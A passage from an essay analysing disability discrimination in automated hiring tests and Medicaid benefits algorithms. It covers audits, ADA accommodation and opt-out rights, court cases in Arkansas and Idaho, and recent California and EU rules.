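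Ordinary group audits are still worth running, because a failure can reveal widespread harm. If the test in the first example had shut out 30 disabled applicants instead of ten, the ratio would have been 0.70. But an employer can't treat a pass as proof that the test is safe for disabled people.

This is close to what Brown, Shetty and Richardson recommended. They explained why statistical audits fall short, but still told employers and vendors to audit their tools thoroughly and regularly, before and after use, preferably through an independent auditor who publishes the methods and results. They also wanted the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors to extend record-keeping to disabled people who apply through algorithmic tools, though they acknowledged that this would not capture all the data. In testimony, Brown likewise asked California to make employers publish their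 audits or at least keep them for inspection. Brown objects to audits that consist only of statistics or that shield an employer from liability.

For disability, the CDT report adds qualitative analysis. Disabled experts would examine how a tool could misrepresent different applicants' skills, and applicants could report problems anonymously. If a test requires rapid key presses, a reviewer who notices this can predict who will fail without any data about applicants. One complaint from someone who couldn't press the keys would be enough to start an investigation, whereas a statistical audit might need many more such people.

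Qualitative review depends on somebody thinking of the problem. Brown wanted employers to identify "all potential sources" of discrimination before using a tool. White, discussing a different method of evaluating algorithms, warned that disabled people's lives are so diverse that evaluators need a great deal of foresight, and the same is true of qualitative review. A reviewer can fairly easily see why a keyboard game might exclude someone with a hand impairment, but will find it much harder to see which disabilities might affect the output of a model that combines hundreds of features of a recorded voice. To assess that model, the reviewer will probably need test recordings as well as expertise, so the review has to combine statistical and qualitative methods.

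### What audit rules cover in 2025 and 2026

The best-known audit requirement, New York City's Local Law 144, covers only race and gender, as Kornilov notes. An employer can comply with it without checking anything about disability.

California's newer rules do cover disability but don't make audits compulsory. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) bars employers from using an automated system that discriminates on any protected basis, including disability. Evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a claim or a defence, as are the quality, scope and results of the testing and the employer's response to them. Unlike the presumption in the 2% bill, this lets a court give a narrow audit little weight. An employer that compared only racial groups would have trouble arguing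 that its audit is good evidence of how the system treats a blind applicant.

The same rules partly meet Brown's request for records by requiring employers to keep selection criteria and data from automated systems for four years. But the demographic data employers must collect from applicants cover race, sex and national origin, not disability, so investigators will still lack the numbers for even a crude comparison.

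The federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule may soon be rescinded. The Justice Department has concluded that they are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The government's personnel office removed references to them from its hiring rules on 31 July 2026, though NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the practical effect on private employers as limited. In July, National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to take final action on rescinding its part of the guidelines in November, effective January 2027. The proposal had reached the White House for review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

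Disabled applicants have little to lose directly from the repeal, because the guidelines never required employers to compare disabled applicants' results with anyone else's. The ADA separately bans screening out disabled individuals, and that ban does not depend on a four-fifths ratio.

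## Individualized assessment, accommodation and the right to opt out

Because the ADA protects each disabled applicant and not just the average one, Brown's remedies also work one person at a time. In an individualized assessment, the employer looks at what the applicant can do with the supports the law entitles them to, instead of inferring it from a pattern. Reasonable accommodation changes the test conditions, for example through extra time or a version that works with a screen reader. An applicant who opts out gets a decision without taking the automated test.

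An employer can offer individualized assessment, accommodation or the right to opt out without offering the other two. An applicant who gets extra time on a personality test still gets a personality score. If another applicant opts out of the test, a recruiter may look at their résumé for only ten seconds, which is too brief to count as an individualized assessment.

### What the ADA requires of hiring tests

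The ADA covers state and local governments and private employers with 15 or more employees. They must make their tests accessible or accommodate people who can't take them, unless they can prove this would be an undue hardship. According to the Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*, a test must measure the relevant skill and not an applicant's impaired sight, hand movement or speech, unless those are what the employer means to test. A school district would break this rule if it rejected a capable applicant for an office job because they did badly on a test that required sight.

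A separate rule covers what the test measures. An employer may not use a criterion that screens out disabled people, individually or as a class, unless it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can't reject someone who could perform the job's essential functions with a reasonable accommodation. For instance, mental arithmetic might matter in a stockroom, but an applicant who uses a calculator may still be qualified.

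The ADA also bans medical examinations before a job offer. Brown testified in 2021 that some employers had used personality tests based on methods for diagnosing mental health disabilities, and argued that putting such a test in software doesn't make it legal. Employers can't solve this problem by offering accommodations, because the ban applies even to accessible examinations.

### Why individual judgment conflicts with mass testing

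In CDT's 2020 hiring report, Brown, Shetty and Richardson explain that vendors typically score applicants by how closely they resemble successful current employees. The ADA's test is instead whether the individual applicant could do the job's essential functions with the supports they are entitled to. Two applicants may get the same low score for memory even though only one of them would manage well with written notes.

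Brown, Shetty and Richardson call individualized assessment "directly in tension" with mass standardized testing. Later in the report they say only that the two "may be" in tension, which is easier to defend. An employer could give 10,000 people the same test and then individually assess anyone who says the result misrepresents them. The conflict becomes serious when the employer decides by score alone, because rejected applicants who never learn what the test measured have no reason to object.

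Some vendors have tried a compromise. The company pymetrics, for example, offered separate settings of its games for people with ADHD, dyslexia or colour-blindness. This costs little to do for thousands of applicants, but the settings are matched to a diagnosis rather than to each person's needs, and in 2020 they didn't help people who couldn't play the games at all.

### One applicant's path through the process

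Suppose an autistic bookkeeper applies to a company that uses recorded video interviews, and the software measures eye contact. Brown, Shetty and Richardson point out that a colour-blind person will recognize a problem as soon as a test asks them to count coloured dots, but an autistic person may not know that software is measuring their gaze. So the employer has to explain beforehand what the tool measures and how to ask for an alternative.

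The bookkeeper then asks for an alternative. The report's suggestions include a live interview and written answers. A live interviewer might also hold a lack of eye contact against the bookkeeper, so written answers are probably the better choice.

The employer must then give those answers equal consideration, which is hard to do if everyone else has a score out of 100 and the manager reads the list from the top. If the employer concludes that the bookkeeper's disability prevents them from doing the job, the report recommends that the employer explain how the tool reached that result and ask the bookkeeper whether they could do the job with accommodations.

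The process can fail at any of these stages, and it depends on the bookkeeper being willing to ask. Many disabled people are extremely reluctant to ask, because the request reveals their disability or draws attention to it. Brown told the California hearing that an inaccessible tool can force applicants to disclose a disability they might otherwise have kept private.

### Making the test optional for everyone

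The 2020 report proposes letting all applicants, disabled or not, choose between the automated test and another hiring process without giving a reason. Employers could also commit to putting a set percentage of applicants through the other process as a control, so that the people who choose it do not stand out.

An invented example shows why the second part matters. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 are disabled. Fifty applicants opt out, and 30 of them are disabled. If a manager knows that someone opted out and guesses that they are disabled, the guess has a 60% chance of being right. If the employer also sends 200 of the other applicants down the same route at random, about 15 of them will be disabled. The route then has 250 people, about 45 of them disabled, and the chance that a person on it is disabled falls to 18%.

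The 200 people in the control group do not get to choose their route, although some may have preferred the automated test. The report doesn't discuss this drawback. The group could also help the employer check whether recruiters penalize people for opting out. They may be doing so if they reject people who opted out far more often than similarly qualified people whom the employer assigned to the same route.

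CDT has since recommended a narrower right. Aboulafia and Claypool (2025), in *Building A Disability-Inclusive AI Ecosystem*, a joint report with the American Association of People with Disabilities, want government guidance to let disabled employees opt out of automated employment tools that accommodations can't make accessible. They would also require an accessible alternative. This is easier for employers to accept, but it brings back the problem of disclosure, since people would presumably have to show that they qualify. It also may not help the autistic bookkeeper, who can finish the video interview but is disadvantaged by how the software interprets their gaze. Aboulafia and Claypool separately ask employers to prove that their tools measure ability to do the job, which would help.

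In 2021 testimony, Brown asked California to require more than an opt-out. Before using a tool, employers would have to investigate every way it might screen out disabled people. For each problem, they would have to offer an effective accommodation, modify the tool or provide an alternative procedure. If none of these would work, the employer "should be prohibited from using the tool".

The prohibition might rarely apply in hiring, because an employer can nearly always offer some alternative. The duty to investigate first would be the bigger change, because at present the applicant usually has to discover the problem.

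### Benefits algorithms, where nobody can opt out

The case for individual judgment is stronger in public benefits, where a mistake can leave someone without the help they need to eat or get out of bed. Brown and colleagues describe Bradley Ledgerwood, an Arkansas man with cerebral palsy who had served as an alderman in his small town. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, paid his parents for 56 hours of care a week based on a nurse's assessment. A new algorithm cut this to 32 hours, though his condition had not changed, and his family began to consider a nursing home.

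The Arkansas tool sorted people into groups with similar abilities who were thought to need similar resources. Such a system gives the wrong amount of care to someone whose needs are unusual for their group, even if the group's average is right. Brown's argument about norms applies here too, although the norm is an average for disabled people themselves.

The overall size of the cuts is less clear. Brown and colleagues give an average of 43%, but that is also the size of Ledgerwood's cut, and their example of the average, a drop from 8 hours a day to 5.5, is a cut of only 31%. Arkansas officials said a substantial share of people gained hours, while recipients complained that the state could not produce data on either increases or cuts.

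Idaho's tool had more basic faults. The state built it from 733 usable records out of 3,512, and assessors copied answers from about 17 pages onto worksheets by hand. The annual budget of Larkin Seiler, an engineering firm employee with cerebral palsy, fell from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012. Program managers could raise a budget only if the person needed the increase for "health and safety", a term the state never defined. More than 4,000 people joined the class action, and a federal judge ruled that the system violated their right to due process.

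Accommodation and opting out are little use in such cases. There is no second Medicaid program to apply to, so a person who refuses the assessment may lose their care. The courts provided procedural protections instead. In Idaho, the judge required the state to explain cuts, disclose the scores behind them and make sure people had a suitable representative to help them appeal. In Arkansas, the courts blocked the algorithm because the state had not told the public it was changing its method, but they did not rule that the method was unfair. Four days later, the state issued an emergency rule to keep using the tool, and a court blocked that too. After the agency introduced an amended version, the legislature made the agency abandon the system.

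Lawyers have also argued that deep cuts to benefits violate the ADA by pushing people into institutions. DREDF's *How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled People’s Constitutional Due Process Rights* (2021) describes a federal appeals court ruling that supports this argument when a policy puts people at risk of institutionalization or isolation at home. According to Brown and colleagues, a similar claim in Florida failed because nobody had lost benefits yet.

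The same dispute arose in Nebraska in 2026. Dow (2026), a disabled blogger who cites reporting by Mike Hixenbaugh, writes that almost 900 disabled Nebraskans have faced cuts and that families describe assessments full of mistakes. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Advocates of Nebraska’s ‘most vulnerable’ call on Pillen to pause funding cuts* that four state lawmakers joined disabled people and their advocates in August in asking the governor to pause the cuts. New Jersey keeps its formula for home-care budgets secret, and the ACLU of New Jersey says the resulting allocations are nearly impossible to challenge.

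Some of these failures are mistakes that a state could correct. Gules-Guctas, in *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, examined 71 court dockets and found that results depart from the law when programmers fail to translate its requirements properly into code. Upturn's *Public Benefits* is more pessimistic, describing home-care algorithms as budgetary tools designed to control access to care, not to meet people's needs. If that is right, letting nurses decide again won't be enough, because a state short of money can tell them to approve fewer hours. But officials would then have to defend the cut as a policy and could not attribute it to a computer.

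### Whether people would judge any better

Human assessors may share the ableism that Brown sees throughout society. In the field study that Trewin cites, human employers responded less often to applicants who mentioned a disability. An applicant who opts out of software assessment may be assessed by a similar employer instead.

Ridhi Shetty answered this objection on the CSIS podcast, saying that algorithms apply, at scale, the standards people designed them to apply. Replacing recruiters with software therefore doesn't remove human bias, and may apply one version of it to every applicant. Shetty also wanted employers to keep reviewing a tool after they start using it, because new risks may appear, and to consult disabled experts, who would notice things others miss.

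The reply is right about scale, but scale can also help. A vendor that finds a bad rule in its software can correct it for every customer at once, which nobody can do for ten thousand hiring managers. People are better at asking follow-up questions. A nurse can ask what an unexpected answer means, but Brown and colleagues note that automated tools may prevent an agency from asking.

This advantage disappears if the person merely approves the computer's answer. Aboulafia and Claypool warn that doctors who use risk scores may show automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated decisions. A recruiter who sees a low score before reading an application may also defer to it. An opt-out is safer than human review in this respect because there is no score to defer to. Aboulafia and Claypool want benefits agencies to keep a human decision process in place while they experiment with AI.

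The case for an opt-out doesn't really depend on recruiters judging disabled applicants better than current software does, and nothing here proves that they do. An applicant may know that a particular test will assess them inaccurately, and a different route gives them at least a chance of avoiding that error.

Individual assessment is also expensive. If a recruiter spends 15 minutes on each application, 10,000 applications take 2,500 hours. Reviewing a tenth of them takes 250 hours, a noticeable but affordable expense for a large company. Brown, Shetty and Richardson reply that savings alone do not meet the ADA's standard of business necessity. States have a harder problem, because money they spend on assessments is not available for care. IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* explains that states adopted new methods partly to contain costs and distribute scarce resources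 as the population aged. A sensible compromise would be to use a formula for a first estimate and require a person to review any large cut before it takes effect.

### When accuracy is not enough

Brown does not want some systems to work better, because they said a tool's accuracy doesn't necessarily correlate with its morality. On the CSIS podcast, they described unlocking another Asian person's phone with their own face, a failure they blamed on training data that favoured white faces. More varied data could fix that, but it would not address Brown's worry about police using facial recognition on protesters.

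Individual remedies don't solve this problem. A protester can't opt out of a police camera, and an accommodation that helped the camera recognize a disabled person's face would make things worse for that person. Brown also described a Florida sheriff's office that used poor grades and school absences to flag young people as potential criminals. An individual assessment could establish that a student missed school because of a disability, but Brown would still object to the police having the list.

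CDT's position on police facial recognition was more moderate. Shetty said the organization supported a moratorium until strong protections were in place, which leaves open later police use. Brown, as an abolitionist, would presumably not accept police use under any safeguards. Shetty also said CDT supported a ban on automated exam proctoring.

*What is the Point of Fairness?* (Bennett and Keyes, 2019) makes a similar argument about technology intended to help disabled people. Drawing on the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann, it lists four limits of fairness. Fairness aims to raise disadvantaged people's status without addressing what more powerful people should give up. It also needs clearly defined traits, tends to consider one identity at a time, and concentrates on particular goods such as jobs, although the standards that exclude people operate across their whole lives.

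Bennett and Keyes's first example is software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and behaviour. Because doctors have mostly recognized autism in white boys, software trained on existing diagnoses may miss other children. A fairness approach would be to diversify the data. Bennett and Keyes argue that this would not change the power doctors hold over autistic people, and that an early diagnosis can harm a child, for instance by exposing them to damaging therapies.

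Their second example is computer vision for blind people, which can identify objects or the person the user is talking to. Better data would help the software recognize household objects from poorer countries, but it would not stop the technology from making surveillance seem more acceptable, or return judgment from the software to the blind person using it.

Bennett and Keyes go too far in calling fairness "highly dangerous" as the focus of work on disability and AI. A girl who can't get support at school because software failed to recognize her autism has a complaint about accuracy, and better data might help her. A blind person may reasonably want to know who has walked into the room, as sighted people do. Brown's approach is more practical because it uses anti-discrimination law where a fairer decision would help and rejects the system where one would not. Brown and colleagues apply the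 same distinction to benefits algorithms, some of which they say may be too dangerous for any regulation to make safe.

### The law in late 2026

The ADA's hiring rules still apply to AI. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, restated this in *Our Tech, Our Future*, a September 2026 essay collection by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues. The Department of Justice guidance, which was still online in July, suggests that employers may need to tell applicants what technology they use and how it will evaluate them, and to make sure that asking for an accommodation doesn't hurt anyone's chances. The guidance isn't binding, and the department can withdraw it at any time. Federal law gives applicants no general right to opt out of an automated test. A disabled applicant can get an alternative only as an accommodation, and usually has to ask for it.

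California has gone further. Its 2025 employment regulations may require employers to accommodate applicants whose disability affects their performance on an automated test, such as one that measures reaction time. But the regulations don't include the compulsory investigation that Brown requested in 2021. The state's privacy regulator also adopted rules, with compliance due from January 2027, that let people opt out of technology that replaces human judgment in important decisions such as hiring. Like the 2020 proposal, this right doesn't require anyone to disclose a disability. But a company can refuse an opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with the power to overturn the decision. Some hiring tools are also exempt if they work as intended and do not discriminate.

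Under a comparable rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where an employer relies on the exceptions for contracts or consent, the applicant can still demand human intervention and contest the result. The word "solely" seems to let employers avoid the rule by having somebody approve each rejection. The EU's highest court made that harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The EU's AI Act, which is taking effect in stages, also requires human oversight of hiring software, but the overseer works for the employer, and applicants don't get a separate way to be assessed.
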